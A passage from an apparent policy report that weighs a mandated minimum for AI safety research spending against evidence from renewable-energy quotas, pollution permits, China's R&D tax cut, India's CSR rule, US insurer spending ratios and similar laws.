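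The most widely quoted count is a 2019 estimate by the International Association of Privacy Professionals that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered a data protection officer. The number of new jobs must be far lower, because the law lets a group of companies share one officer. An organisation can also hire an outside contractor, who may serve many clients, or give the role to an employee who keeps other duties.

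There seems to be no causal study of how many people organisations hired because European law required them to have a data protection officer. Germany would be a good place for one. It had required many companies to have such an officer for decades before the European law, and in late 2019 it raised the threshold in its national rule from 10 people regularly processing personal data to 20. Researchers could compare privacy staff at companies just below and just above the new threshold, before and after the change. If the smaller companies kept their officers, the rule was probably no longer the reason they employed them.

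The officers' work is also hard to measure. The law requires them to advise and train staff, monitor compliance, advise on risk assessments and deal with the regulator. An officer who persuades a hospital to delete old records leaves less for a thief to steal. Another may spend the same week updating the hospital's register of what data it holds, which is also part of the job and might help in an investigation, but protects patients only indirectly. The law forbids employers to tell officers how to do their work or to dismiss them for doing it, but officers can't stop a project they think is dangerous.

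European regulators surveyed data protection officers in 2023. Most said they had the necessary skills and clearly defined tasks, but the regulators also found some with too few resources or conflicting duties. The answers describe working conditions, so they can't show whether people's data became safer.

A law requiring each AI developer to appoint a safety officer would be easy to enforce, because a regulator would only have to ask for a name. But a developer could comply by giving the title to a lawyer or to someone who already does the work, so the law might add very little research. Requiring a minimum number of full-time safety researchers would be more demanding, but it would give developers a reason to relabel capability researchers as safety staff.

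### Moving people into a field

A law can create a post directly, but filling it with someone new to the field is harder, because that depends on pay, training and what the person would have to give up.

Saussay, Sato and colleagues (2022) compared advertisements for high-carbon and low-carbon jobs in engineering and construction. The researchers found that the two kinds of job need similar skills and tend to be in similar places, and concluded that moving workers between them need not be particularly costly. However, the high-carbon jobs pay significantly more, which gives engineers a good reason not to move even if they would need little retraining.

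Chan and Zhou found that employment rose most among people aged 16 to 35 and among those who hadn't finished high school, for whom the effect was about four times the average. Some jobs on solar sites require only a 10-hour safety course and no experience, so a mandate can fill them within months. AI safety research often requires years of training, and the existing field is small, so a floor would probably draw in new people much more slowly than a solar boom does.

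Solar growth also reduced public-sector employment in the same zones. One possible reason is that private employers raised wages more than public ones did, and public employees left. A safety floor could similarly draw staff away from government bodies that test AI models, since they need many of the same people as the developers they examine. This would weaken outside checks on developers even as their own safety teams grew.

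Researchers have to follow individual workers to find out whether a rule enlarges a field. Gilbert, Hoen and Gagarin (2024), in *Analysis of wind energy's effect on local employment and income*, assembled employment and earnings records for 96% of workers in 23 states from 2000 to 2020, linked to where each worker lived. CleanTechnica's *Do Large-Scale Wind Projects Increase Local Employment* (2024) reports that wind projects led to a lasting increase in local employment. Such records could also show what people did before they worked on a wind farm and whether their old employers replaced them.

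The same exercise would be fairly cheap for AI safety because far fewer people are involved. A regulator could ask each developer for the previous employer and type of work of everyone it hired to meet the floor, then ask those employers whether they had filled the vacancies. It would need to collect the same information for a year or two before the floor took effect, since some people would have moved into safety research anyway.

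## Patent studies of whether rules change research

A safety floor could double the number of people doing safety research without much changing what they work on. An electricity supplier can meet a renewable quota by buying turbines that factories already make, but much AI safety work is a search for methods that don't exist yet, such as a dependable way to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. So it matters whether rules can also prompt new research.

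Induced innovation is the idea that prices and rules influence what researchers work on. If petrol becomes more expensive, for example, fuel-efficient cars become easier to sell, so a car maker has a reason to move engineers onto fuel economy. Economists usually test the idea with patents, because patent offices date them and sort them by technology, while research budgets are rarely that detailed. The studies cover energy, pollution and medicine, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

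Energy prices seem to steer research. In *Promoting Clean Energy Innovation at the State and Local Level* (2020), David Popp reviews the evidence, including his own earlier estimate that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually produces 3.5% more American patents in alternative energy and energy efficiency, with an average delay of almost four years. He also cites a 2016 study of the car industry by Aghion and colleagues, in which a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents for low-emission vehicles, such as electric and hybrid cars, and 7% fewer for improving combustion engines.

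Suppose a car maker would otherwise file 100 low-emission patents and 500 engine patents. If fuel were 10% more expensive, those estimates imply it would file 110 and 465, so it would do less research overall but more of the clean kind. A safety floor wouldn't slow capability research in the same way, though some people would like it to. Expensive fuel makes combustion engines less attractive to buyers, but a safety floor doesn't make a more capable model harder to sell, so it would reduce capability research only by taking money or chips away from it.

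### Quotas and guaranteed prices

Johnstone, Haščič and Popp published a widely cited comparison of renewable energy policies in 2010. They counted European Patent Office filings from 1978 to 2003 by inventors in 23 countries and tested how the counts changed with each country's policies. Some countries had quotas that suppliers met with certificates. Others had feed-in tariffs, under which the government guaranteed producers a price for renewable electricity that often varied by technology.

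According to Popp's summary of the results, innovation in countries with quotas focused on wind, historically the cheapest renewable. Feed-in tariffs supported technologies further from being competitive, such as solar power and electricity from waste.

For example, suppose wind power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and solar costs $200. Suppliers under a quota will buy wind, so an inventor who cuts the cost of wind to $55 will find plenty of customers, but one who cuts solar to $150 will find none because it still costs more than wind. If the government instead guarantees solar producers $210, they keep every dollar they cut from their costs, so they will pay for better panels. Germany once set its guaranteed price for solar at more than seven times its guaranteed price for wind.

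The evidence on solar is weaker than it first appeared. While working on *Flexibility in the selection of patent counts* (2020), Bruns and Kalthaus noticed that the solar model lacked the variable needed to control for New Zealand's fixed characteristics. Johnstone, Haščič and Popp's *Erratum to: Renewable Energy Policies and Technological Innovation* (2017) gives corrected estimates. In the most detailed version of the model, the estimated effect of feed-in tariffs on solar patents fell by about 60% and was just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.063). It stayed significant in two simpler versions. The effect of quotas on solar patents was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all three versions, before and after the correction.

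The contrast between quotas and tariffs therefore holds, but its size is unreliable because a variable missing for one country can change it that much.

Larger subsidies don't necessarily produce more research. *The Impact of the German Feed-in Tariff Scheme on Innovation* finds that the tariffs had a positive effect on patents. Subsidies rose a great deal under the second of the two schemes, but its effect on patents was not significantly different from the first's.

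Public research spending had a significant effect on solar patents in every corrected version, though the estimates fell by more than half. Like public research spending, a safety floor would fund research directly instead of creating customers for a finished product. But a government agency can fund work that no company would choose, whereas under a general floor the developer would choose the projects, and would probably pick whatever is cheap and nearly ready.

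### Scrubbers before and after tradable permits

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's smoke. In 1977 Congress required most new US coal plants to install one that removed 90% of the gas, or 70% if the plant's emissions were already low. In 1990 it replaced this requirement with tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) compares the inventions that followed each law.

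Under the first law, a plant gained nothing by removing more than 90% of its emissions, but under the second it could sell the permits it no longer needed. For a plant that would emit 10,000 tons a year without a scrubber, removing 95% instead of 90% would free 500 permits a year, worth about $50,000 at $100 each, roughly where prices settled.

Popp's data cover 180 scrubbers that began operating between 1973 and 1997. Of the 41 installed under the 1977 requirement, 18 removed exactly 90% and only seven removed more. Of the 26 he assigns to the period after 1990, 19 removed at least 95%.

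To find out whether inventions explained the improvement, he built a measure of the knowledge available in each year t:

$$K_t = \sum_{s=0}^{\infty} e^{-0.1s}\left(1 - e^{-0.25(s+1)}\right) PAT_{t-s}$$

Here $PAT_{t-s}$ is the number of sulphur dioxide patents granted s years earlier. The first factor shrinks as a patent becomes obsolete, and the second grows as other engineers learn about it. A new patent gets a weight of 0.22, which rises to 0.48 after four years and falls to about 0.13 after twenty. Popp then estimated how the stock of knowledge affected the performance and running costs of new scrubbers, adjusting for regulations and the price of low-sulphur coal.

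Inventors produced about 71 patents a year between 1979 and 1991. Four years after they were granted, a year's worth of these patents had raised the share of sulphur dioxide that new scrubbers removed by only 0.02 percentage points. Between 1992 and 1997 inventors produced slightly fewer patents, 66 a year, but a year's worth raised the share by 1.58 points.

The earlier patents made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not make the air cleaner. Each patent saved about $4,077 a year per scrubber, out of average running costs of $3.05 million, so 71 patents would cut those costs by almost a tenth. Popp estimates that one such patent saved the industry about $6 million in total. A typical American patent takes roughly $1.5 million of research spending, so the research was worth doing.

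The older patents had almost no effect on removal, even when Popp assumed that knowledge spreads so slowly that a patent has its greatest effect after 17 years, when permit trading had begun. He did this to check whether the older inventions could have cleaned the air better but plants had no reason to use them before trading began.

These numbers overestimate the permits' effect. Plants could now choose whether to install a scrubber, and in 1995 more than half of the reduction in emissions came from switching fuels, for instance to low-sulphur coal. The plants that still chose scrubbers were probably those that would gain most from a very good one. The stock of post-1990 patents also grew throughout the decade, so anything else that steadily improved scrubbers would look like an effect of those patents. The permits didn't increase research either. Patenting had peaked before trading began,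 and Popp found no upswing afterwards, possibly because permits were much cheaper than forecast and railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheap.

A law requiring AI models to pass a fixed safety test would be much like the 90% standard. Developers would have good reason to look for cheaper ways to pass, but little reason to do better than the test requires. The permits would be hard to copy because regulators can measure sulphur dioxide in tons but have no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model.

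Under a spending floor, a developer that finds a way to do the same safety research for half the money still has to spend the full amount, so the floor doesn't reward cheaper or better methods.

### Companies in Europe's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System makes power plants and factories hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Patents belong to companies, but the system's criteria for inclusion apply to individual plants, so two similar companies can face different rules if only one owns a plant that meets the criteria.

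In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used the EU Emissions Trading System's inclusion criteria to estimate its effect on patenting. They found that it increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10%, but found no effect on other companies. The increase for Europe as a whole was therefore nearly 1%, which implies that regulated companies produce roughly a tenth of Europe's low-carbon patents.

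Calel and Dechezleprêtre also found that the extra patents did not crowd out patents for other technologies. This would be good news for a safety floor, since it suggests that companies can expand one kind of research without shrinking another. But the test may have been too weak to detect crowding out. Their slides on an early version of the study report more than 25,000 patents from the companies in the sample, about 2% of them for low-carbon technologies. If the final sample was similar, a 10% increase in low-carbon patents would equal only 0.2% of all the companies' patents. Even if every new low-carbon patent had replaced some other patent, the drop would be very hard to tell apart from normal variation in patenting. A floor that took 25% of a developer's compute would put far more pressure on its other research.

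The study's method may be more useful for AI than its result. If a safety floor applied only above a compute threshold, researchers could compare developers just above the threshold with those just below. But there might be only a handful of each, and a developer near the threshold could train a slightly smaller model to stay under it.

*Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (2026) calculates how much renewable energy subsidy reaches each firm. It focuses on comparing policies, including feed-in tariffs and research subsidies, whereas an earlier study of Europe's electricity sector concentrated on energy prices. Firm-level evidence would help in choosing between a floor and a subsidy for AI developers, because national averages mix companies that a policy affects with many that it doesn't.

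### Near-ready methods and new science

The wind result suggests that a quota mostly encourages research on the technologies closest to being usable. If so, demand created by law should affect basic science less than it affects patents. Popp tested this in 2016 by linking scientific publications on energy to government research funding. Another $1 million of funding led to one or two more publications, sometimes up to ten years later. Market conditions and policies that create demand had little effect on publications, although other studies had found that they affect private research.

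A study of biofuels that Popp cites found a similar pattern. Government support for research did not increase patenting in conventional biofuels, which were already mature, but it was important for more advanced ones. Popp concludes that public money should go to technologies far from commercial use, because companies will work on the others anyway once there are customers for them.

In a 2004 paper, Amy Finkelstein studied American health policies that had raised the expected demand for vaccines against certain diseases. Companies responded by starting more clinical trials of new vaccines for those diseases, but she found little sign of more early-stage research. A company can't begin a clinical trial without a candidate vaccine, so the higher expected demand seems mainly to have led companies to finish developing candidates they already had.

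For AI, the nearest equivalent to assured demand would be a rule that hospitals and banks may buy only systems with certain safeguards. On this evidence, developers would test and install the safeguards they already know how to build. That could prevent a lot of harm, but it probably wouldn't produce methods for controlling systems much more capable than today's, which is what many supporters of a safety floor want the money for.

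A floor could work better if it included a separate minimum for early research, as some renewable standards do for solar, but developers might relabel ordinary work to meet that minimum.

Rules sometimes encourage innovation more than prices do. Popp reports that higher energy prices do little to encourage better insulation, because builders install it, residents rarely see it and it is hard to change later. Stricter building codes, however, did lead to innovation in home energy efficiency. Some AI safety work is also hard for customers to see. They can tell whether a chatbot is fast or polite but can't easily tell how it would behave in a rare and dangerous situation, so that kind of safety may not earn companies enough to pay for research on it. This seems to me a better argument for a mandate than anything in the wind and solar data.

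### What patent counts can hide

A patent records that someone filed an invention and a patent office accepted it as new. Some patents are extremely valuable and many are worth almost nothing, so the number of patents can be a misleading measure of progress. In Popp's scrubber study, the number of patents fell while their effect on pollution rose.

Even the number of patents in a field is uncertain, because it depends on how researchers search for and filter them. Bruns and Kalthaus collected 51 methods that earlier researchers had used to find solar patents. Some used patent offices' technical categories, some used keywords, and some combined the two. A category defined by light absorption also includes digital cameras, while a keyword search misses patents whose inventors avoid the obvious words to keep competitors from noticing. Bruns and Kalthaus combined each search with six standards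 of quality, which gave them 306 different counts of what should have been the same activity.

They then re-ran two leading studies, including the one by Johnstone and colleagues, with every count. For nearly all the policies, some counts gave a statistically significant positive effect and others a significant negative one. A researcher who tried several counts and reported only one that gave a significant result could therefore support almost any conclusion, perhaps without meaning to.

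The results were more consistent when the searches matched the technology in the original study. With those searches, the significant negative estimates of the effect of public research spending on solar patents disappeared, and most of the remaining estimates were positive. The main findings seem fairly reliable for the direction of the effects but not for their size.

Some critics object that these studies count filings instead of useful results, and the findings do depend on which patents are counted. Public research spending tended to have a clear positive effect when Bruns and Kalthaus counted first filings or all granted patents. With most of the stricter standards, such as counting only inventions filed in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States, the estimates clustered around zero. Bruns and Kalthaus suggest that subsidies may increase the amount of inventing without necessarily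 producing high-quality research. The standard also changes national comparisons. Japan has more than 65% of solar patents by first filings but only 27% by the three-region standard, behind the United States with 37%. Japan's first-filing count is high partly because its patent office allowed only one claim per patent until 1988.

AI safety researchers mostly publish papers and code, so anyone studying the effect of a safety floor would probably count papers, and would be as free as patent researchers to choose keywords and quality standards. The law could also distort the count if it led developers to put "safety" in the titles of papers they would have written anyway. Those doing the count could limit both problems by publishing their search terms before the floor took effect.

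Researchers could also copy the most useful part of Popp's scrubber study, which matched inventions with the measured performance of scrubbers in use. For AI, they would record which published safety methods developers adopt and test whether models that use them fail less often than models that don't.

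## Studies of laws that fix a share of spending

Some laws require companies to put a fixed share of their sales, profits or wages towards a stated purpose. None covers AI, so they are only an analogy, though a closer one than rules on electricity or emissions.

| Law | Required share | Purpose | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, from 2008 | 3%, 4% or 6% of sales, depending on size | Research and development | It gets no tax cut |
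| India, from 2014 | 2% of average profit | Social causes | It must explain why |
| United States, from 2011 | 80% or 85% of insurance premiums | Medical care | It refunds the difference to customers |
| Brazil, from the late 1990s | 1% of revenue from the most productive oil fields | Research, much of it at universities | It breaches its contract |
| United Kingdom, from 2017 | 0.5% of large employers' wages | Apprenticeships | The government collects the money as a tax |

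Researchers have compared companies affected by the Chinese, Indian and American rules with unaffected companies. The Brazilian and British levies help answer the separate question of whether it matters that the money leaves the company.

### China's tax cut for research

The Chinese programme, InnoCom, rewards research spending without requiring it. From 2008, qualifying companies paid 15% tax on profits instead of the ordinary 25%. To qualify, companies with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million) had to report research spending of at least 3% of sales. The minimum was 4% for medium-sized companies and 6% for those with sales below 50 million yuan. Applicants also needed enough graduates and high-tech products, and had to go through a special audit.

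A company just below its threshold gets no tax cut, so a little more research can pay for itself immediately. For example, a manufacturer with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 25 million (2.5% of sales) would save about 10 million in tax by reporting another 5 million of research.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies piled up right at the lines, a pattern economists call bunching, and each size group bunched only at its own line. If the lines had made no difference, roughly as many large companies would have reported 2.9% as 3.1%. Large foreign-owned companies did not bunch before 2008, when they already paid low tax rates and had little reason to qualify. They started to bunch at 3% after the government ended their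 special rates.

Chen and colleagues estimated the increase by using companies far from each line to work out how many would have reported each share without the tax cut. In 2011, reported research was about 25% higher among large companies in the affected range, 17% higher among medium-sized ones and 10% higher among small ones. About half of the large companies and 80% of the small ones that could have moved up to the line did not, at least partly because of the other conditions.

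### How much of the research was real

Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, like office equipment and business travel. If a company relabels some travel costs as research, its total administrative expenses stay the same but the part that isn't research falls. Chen and colleagues found such a fall exactly at the thresholds for research spending. Among large companies, other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the 3% these companies had to spend on research. Such expenses did not drop at the thresholds meant for companies of other sizes.

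Other ways of gaming the rule seem to have been rare. A company could have reached 3% by understating its sales, but reported sales did not dip at the thresholds. Inventing expenses is hard in China because the tax authority holds invoices from a company's business partners.

Some of the drop may have causes other than relabelling. A company might have cut its travel budget to pay for research, or its accountants might have found research they had previously missed. Companies also chose whether to take part, so the drop alone can't measure relabelling. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company weighs up real research, relabelling and staying out, and fitted it to the data on large companies. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the research that participating companies reported. The share varied from about 4% at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth and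 was highest in companies with few promising projects.

Relabelling makes up 24.2% of all reported research, but a much larger share of the increase. A large company that reports spending 3% of sales on research actually spends about 2.3%. In the model, the median participant raised its real research by 16.4%, so such a company would have spent about 1.95% without the tax cut. Its reported research rises by 1.05 percentage points, only about 0.32 of them real. By this rough calculation, which combines an average with a median, relabelling accounts for about 70% of the increase. If the same were true of the imaginary AI developer required to report another $600 million of safety spending, only about $180 million would be new.

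The model also suggests that a company can overstate its research slightly at little risk, but that the expected cost rises quickly as the overstatement grows. Companies therefore combined relabelling with real research. This behaviour falls between the two simple assumptions about a safety floor, that companies relabel a fixed fraction or that they relabel all they can before spending anything new.

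The real research seemed to be worth something, since doubling it raised a company's productivity by an estimated 9%. But certification and relabelling use up resources without producing anything. Chen and colleagues calculate that if companies learned nothing from each other's research, the programme would leave the country slightly worse off, almost entirely because of those costs. They think the programme can be justified because research usually spreads to other companies. The case for a safety floor depends even more on benefits to outsiders, so a floor that produced mostly private know-how would be hard to defend.

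### India's 2% rule

India's rule first applied to the financial year that ended in March 2015. It covers any company with profits above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), sales above 10 billion rupees or net worth above 5 billion. The board must set up a committee on corporate social responsibility and see that the company spends 2% of its average profit over the previous three years on causes such as education, health, the environment and the arts.

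The original rule was a weak mandate. A company that spent less than 2% only had to explain why. If it offered no explanation, the fine was 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each day after, or about $5,800 for a whole year. India tightened the rule in 2021, and companies must now generally transfer unspent money to a designated fund or account. The studies below mainly concern the weaker version.

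In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) compared companies that met at least one threshold with companies that met none, using data for 2012 to 2015. They estimate that the rule increased social spending by about 6 million rupees per covered company, which is 9% of what the average company with any such spending had reported the year before. The probability that a covered company reported some social spending rose by 33 percentage points.

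Part of this increase may reflect a change in reporting rather than in spending. Before 2015 most Indian companies did not have to disclose social spending, and for 2014 the database had figures for only 893 of 4,628 companies. Dharmapala and Khanna treated the others as having spent nothing, so a company that had funded a village school for years without reporting it would look like a new donor once it had to disclose. When they used only the figures that companies had reported, the estimated increase was larger, at 9.7 million rupees. This is some evidence that the increase was real, although companies that chose to disclose early may not be typical.

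The 100 largest companies provide better evidence, because India's securities regulator had made them disclose their social spending in the year before the rule took effect. Companies that had spent less than 2% spent more afterwards, while those that had spent more cut back towards 2%. Total spending by the 100 companies still rose. Dharmapala and Khanna's tests suggest that the cuts weren't just a return to normal after a year of unusually high spending.

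Investors seem to have expected companies near the profit threshold to benefit little from the spending. When the government announced a strictly compulsory version of the rule in August 2010, companies just above the threshold lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their market value compared with those just below. A permanent charge of 2% on profits should lower a company's value by about 2% if it gets nothing in return. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that the cost of committees and paperwork might explain the rest of the loss. One version of the loss estimate is only marginally significant, and later announcements of a weaker rule had no clear effect.

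### Companies that already gave more

Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that Indian companies that had spent voluntarily before the rule reduced their spending once it covered them. This is the Indian finding that matters most for AI, because some developers may already do more safety research than a spending minimum would require.

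The size of the fall is uncertain. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) reports that companies that had voluntarily spent more than 2% cut their spending by 33%. An earlier working paper by Rajgopal and Tantri put the fall at 67%, according to Columbia Business School. Since two teams of researchers found that spending fell, that finding seems fairly reliable, but estimates this far apart are a poor basis for predicting how much any other company would cut.

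Rajgopal and Tantri explain the cuts by arguing that the law made giving less useful for a company's reputation. When giving was voluntary, a company that gave 4% of its profits stood out as virtuous and perhaps as a maker of good products. Once every large company had to give 2%, customers could no longer easily tell whether a company was being generous or obeying the law, so the extra 2% earned less goodwill. An Indian executive complained that giving had been "a big reputation builder" and was now a matter of legal compliance.

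The changes in advertising fit this explanation. Companies that had given generously before the rule advertised more after it, probably to replace the reputation that giving had earned them. Dharmapala and Khanna found that the fraction of all covered companies that advertised went down, but many of those companies had given nothing before. They may have moved money from advertising to social causes because both improve their image. If so, some of the new social spending replaced advertising. The evidence for this is weaker among small companies, where the drop in advertising was similar but not statistically significant.

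Columbia Business School also claims that the rule reduced India's total social spending, but the evidence for this looks weak. Dharmapala and Khanna found an increase among the 100 largest companies, and in the abstract of their published article, Rajgopal and Tantri report a fall only for the companies that had given voluntarily. Suppose the generous companies had supplied 60% of all the money and then cut their giving by a third. The total would have dropped only if everyone else had raised their giving by less than 50%. A larger increase seems quite possible, because many covered companies had reported no giving at all.

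A safety floor could raise or lower total safety spending, depending on how much developers already spent. Suppose three developers each have a research budget of $10 billion. If two spend 4% on safety and the third spends 16%, the total is $2.4 billion. If a 10% floor then moved all three to exactly 10%, the total would rise by $0.6 billion to $3 billion. A regulator who looked only at the two low spenders would report a gain of $1.2 billion, missing the third developer's cut. If the third developer had been spending 25%, the total would fall from $3.3 billion to $3 billion.

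A legislature could forbid developers to spend a smaller share on safety than they did before the law. That would protect the 25%, but developers who expected such a law would have good reason to keep their safety budgets small until it passed. A safer approach might be to publish each developer's share, so that those who exceeded the minimum could still get credit.

### Health insurers and the cost of care

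The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, requires insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care. Since 2011 the minimum has been 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85% for large employers. Under the 80% minimum, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 on care must rebate $1 to its customers. Insurers paid more than $1 billion in these rebates for 2011.

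Lawmakers wanted lower premiums, but an insurer can also reach the ratio by spending more on care, which is usually more attractive. Before the law, affected insurers in the individual market spent about $71 of every $100 in premiums on care. Such an insurer could reach 80% by cutting the premium to $88.75, which would leave it $17.75 for administration and profit. Or it could keep charging $100 and let medical spending rise to $80, which would leave it $20.

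*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) uses annual data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that were below the floor before the law with insurers that were above it or exempt. In the individual market, the affected insurers' ratio rose by 7.3 percentage points, close to the 8 points by which they had typically missed the floor. Their medical spending per customer was about 7% higher than it would otherwise have been, and 11% higher by 2013. Premiums showed no lasting change, though they may have fallen slightly in the first year, before insurers had time to adjust. In the group market, where most insurers were already closer to the floor, medical spending rose by about 2%, though this estimate is imprecise.

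A company can also meet a percentage floor by reducing the total used to calculate it, but American insurers mostly spent more instead, and Chinese manufacturers did not reduce their reported sales. An AI developer would presumably rather add safety spending than cut other research, at least while the floor was low.

Relabelling played a small part. Insurers can count spending on programmes that improve patients' health, such as efforts to prevent medical errors, toward the required share, which gave them a reason to move office costs into this category. But these programmes took up only about 1% of premiums, and a sudden increase would have attracted attention. Most of the counted money goes to hospitals and doctors, who know what they received.

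Spending did rise, but what patients got for it is much less clear. Insurers may have offered more generous cover. They may also have bargained less hard with hospitals, since an insurer below 80% bears the full cost of keeping medical bills down and must hand the savings to its customers. Administrative spending seems to have fallen, which fits the second explanation, though the data on it start only in 2010. Cicala and colleagues could not separate the two explanations and make no claim about whether the country gained overall.

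A safety floor could lead to the same kind of waste, since it doesn't reward a developer for saving money. The developer could also charge its own safety team more for chips. If the internal price rose from $2 to $3 an hour, reported spending on chips would rise by half without any extra experiments. A floor measured in compute would prevent this markup, though the team could still run wasteful experiments.

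Insurers already above the 80% floor responded differently from India's generous companies. The distribution of their ratios barely changed, and unaffected insurers in states with affected competitors may even have raised theirs slightly. A likely reason is that insurers have limited control over how ill their customers are and can't suddenly stop paying their bills. Voluntary safety research is easier to cut, so India is probably the better guide to how AI companies already above a floor would respond.

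### Money that has to leave the company

Brazil's contracts for its most productive oil fields require companies to spend 1% of the revenue from those fields on research and development. Under the standard terms, at least half of that money has to go to universities and institutes that the oil regulator has approved, and the company can spend the rest in its own laboratories.

The two halves of the rule allow different kinds of evasion. In its own laboratories, a company can describe its engineers' routine work as research, as Chinese manufacturers did with administrative costs. It can't do that with money it has paid to a university, which keeps its own accounts and can show what work it did. But the company may already have been paying the same university for similar work. The university might also move scientists from other subjects to the oil project, reducing research in those subjects.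 Comparing the company's university contracts before and after the rule would show whether it was already funding similar work, and staff records would show whether scientists had been moved.

Under the British apprenticeship levy, as introduced in 2017, employers pay the full levy to the government. The levy is 0.5% of wages, minus an allowance of £15,000 a year, so an employer with a wage bill of £10 million pays £35,000. In England the money goes into an account that the employer can use only for approved apprenticeship training. Under the original terms, the employer lost any money it had not used within two years.

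Employers can't avoid a tax of this kind by relabelling other spending, but the tax doesn't guarantee that they will train more people. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 the year before to about 376,000 in the levy's first full year. The government changed other apprenticeship rules at the same time, so the levy may not have caused the fall. Employers also spent some of the money on management courses for existing staff, which some of them relabelled as apprenticeships. They might have paid for some of these courses anyway.

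Access is a bigger problem for outsiders paid to do AI safety research than for those paid under oil or apprenticeship rules. University researchers can study an oil company's rock samples from outside the company, but many safety experiments need a developer's newest models and a great deal of compute. The AI Futures Project's plan includes an option to donate compute to safety nonprofits, but this wouldn't give them access to the models. A split like Brazil's might work better, with part of the spending floor reserved for outside researchers and developers required to give them access.

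### Features that went with real increases

These laws differ in too many ways to credit a result to any single feature, but one informative contrast is how much a company saved by ignoring the rule. An American insurer that missed the ratio by $10 million had to give back $10 million, so it gained nothing by underspending. For a large Indian company, the fine was trivial compared with the required 2% of its profits. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of India's 100 largest companies were still below the minimum, according to an auditor's count reported by Columbia Business School.

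Checking companies' actual spending also made a difference. Before the federal law, 29 American states had minimum ratios for health insurers, but regulators often relied on forecasts that insurers submitted when they asked to raise premiums. In 2010, in the states whose minimum for individual policies was at least 75%, more than 40% of coverage was in plans that missed it. A minimum for AI safety spending would have the same weakness if regulators accepted a developer's research plan at the start of the year.

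Audits work better when inspectors have few companies to cover. Chen and colleagues simulated replacing InnoCom with a tax credit open to every company that did research. If companies could not relabel, the credit would produce additional research far more cheaply than InnoCom. But the tax office would have to spread its auditors across all those companies. If companies relabelled 24% of their research, the credit would cost about 65% more per unit of real research than InnoCom did. The credit was cheaper only when relabelling fell below about 14%. A safety floor for a handful of large developers would have the advantage of covering few companies, but would lose some of it if lawmakers extended the floor to hundreds of smaller ones.

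The definition matters because it determines how much existing activity a company can count. A paid hospital bill is fairly hard to dispute. India's list of causes is so broad that almost any good work qualifies, although the rules exclude spending that a company would have made in the normal course of business. That exclusion is sensible, but an inspector can apply it only by knowing what the company did before the rules took effect. The studies of India show how hard this is without earlier records. AI developers would therefore need to report their safety spending, using the law's own definition, before a minimum applied.

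Outside recipients make relabelling harder only if they are independent. *Beyond disclosure*, a later paper on the Indian rule, raises the possibility that companies send the money through opaque channels that benefit their managers or shareholders, or to government projects that win them political favour. An AI developer could similarly fund an institute that avoids publishing results the developer would dislike. Letting a public body choose the recipients would reduce that risk, though it might favour research that suited the government.

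## Energy rules for data centres and limits on chips

Rules on electricity and chips let each AI developer decide how to use what it gets, unlike India's 2% rule or the American minimum for health insurers. Several governments already have such rules, so there is early evidence from the computing industry itself, mostly about electricity, construction and trade. No published study seems to have measured whether developers did more or less safety research after one of these rules took effect.

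### What a developer might do with less compute

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 5 of them for safety, and loses 20 because of a limit on chips or electricity. If it cuts all uses of compute by a fifth, safety falls to 4 units. To keep using 5 units for safety, it has to raise safety's share of its compute from 5% to 6.25% of the remaining 80 units.

The developer might not cut every use equally. The table starts from the split in Gan's model, with 50 units for capability research and 45 for customers, and assumes that the developer cuts every use it doesn't protect by the same percentage.

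| What the developer protects | Capability research | Customers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Customers | 31.8 | 45 | 3.2 |
| Capability research | 50 | 27 | 3 |
| Safety | 39.5 | 35.5 | 5 |

A developer facing an input limit seems most likely to protect its service to customers or its capability research, since customers bring in revenue and research keeps the company competitive. Safety work does worst in those two cases. To keep safety work from shrinking, an input limit must come with a rule on allocation, such as a 6.25% minimum for safety, or apply to a developer that has its own reason to protect safety work. A company would have such a reason if it had to pass a safety test before selling its next model.

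Most limits slow a company's growth without taking away chips it already has. A developer might have 100 units of compute, use 5% of them for safety work, and plan to grow to 200 units. If a limit held it to 160 and the share stayed the same, its safety compute would still rise from 5 units to 8, though it would have reached 10 without the limit.

### Germany's efficiency and heat rules

Germany passed its Energy Efficiency Act in 2023. The main measure for data centres is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other equipment use half as much electricity as the computers.

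Data centres that open from July 2026 may have a PUE of at most 1.2 and must reuse 20% of their heat by July 2028, according to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. For older data centres, the law firm Gleiss Lutz gives PUE limits of 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030, which the German government wants to relax to 1.6 and 1.4.

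The relaxation is part of a bill that the Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated on 24 September 2026. The bill would give new data centres four years instead of two to meet the efficiency limits, and would require them to reuse heat only if a suitable heating network was nearby (Bundestag, *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten*, 2026). According to the netzpolitik.org article, the final vote was due in November.

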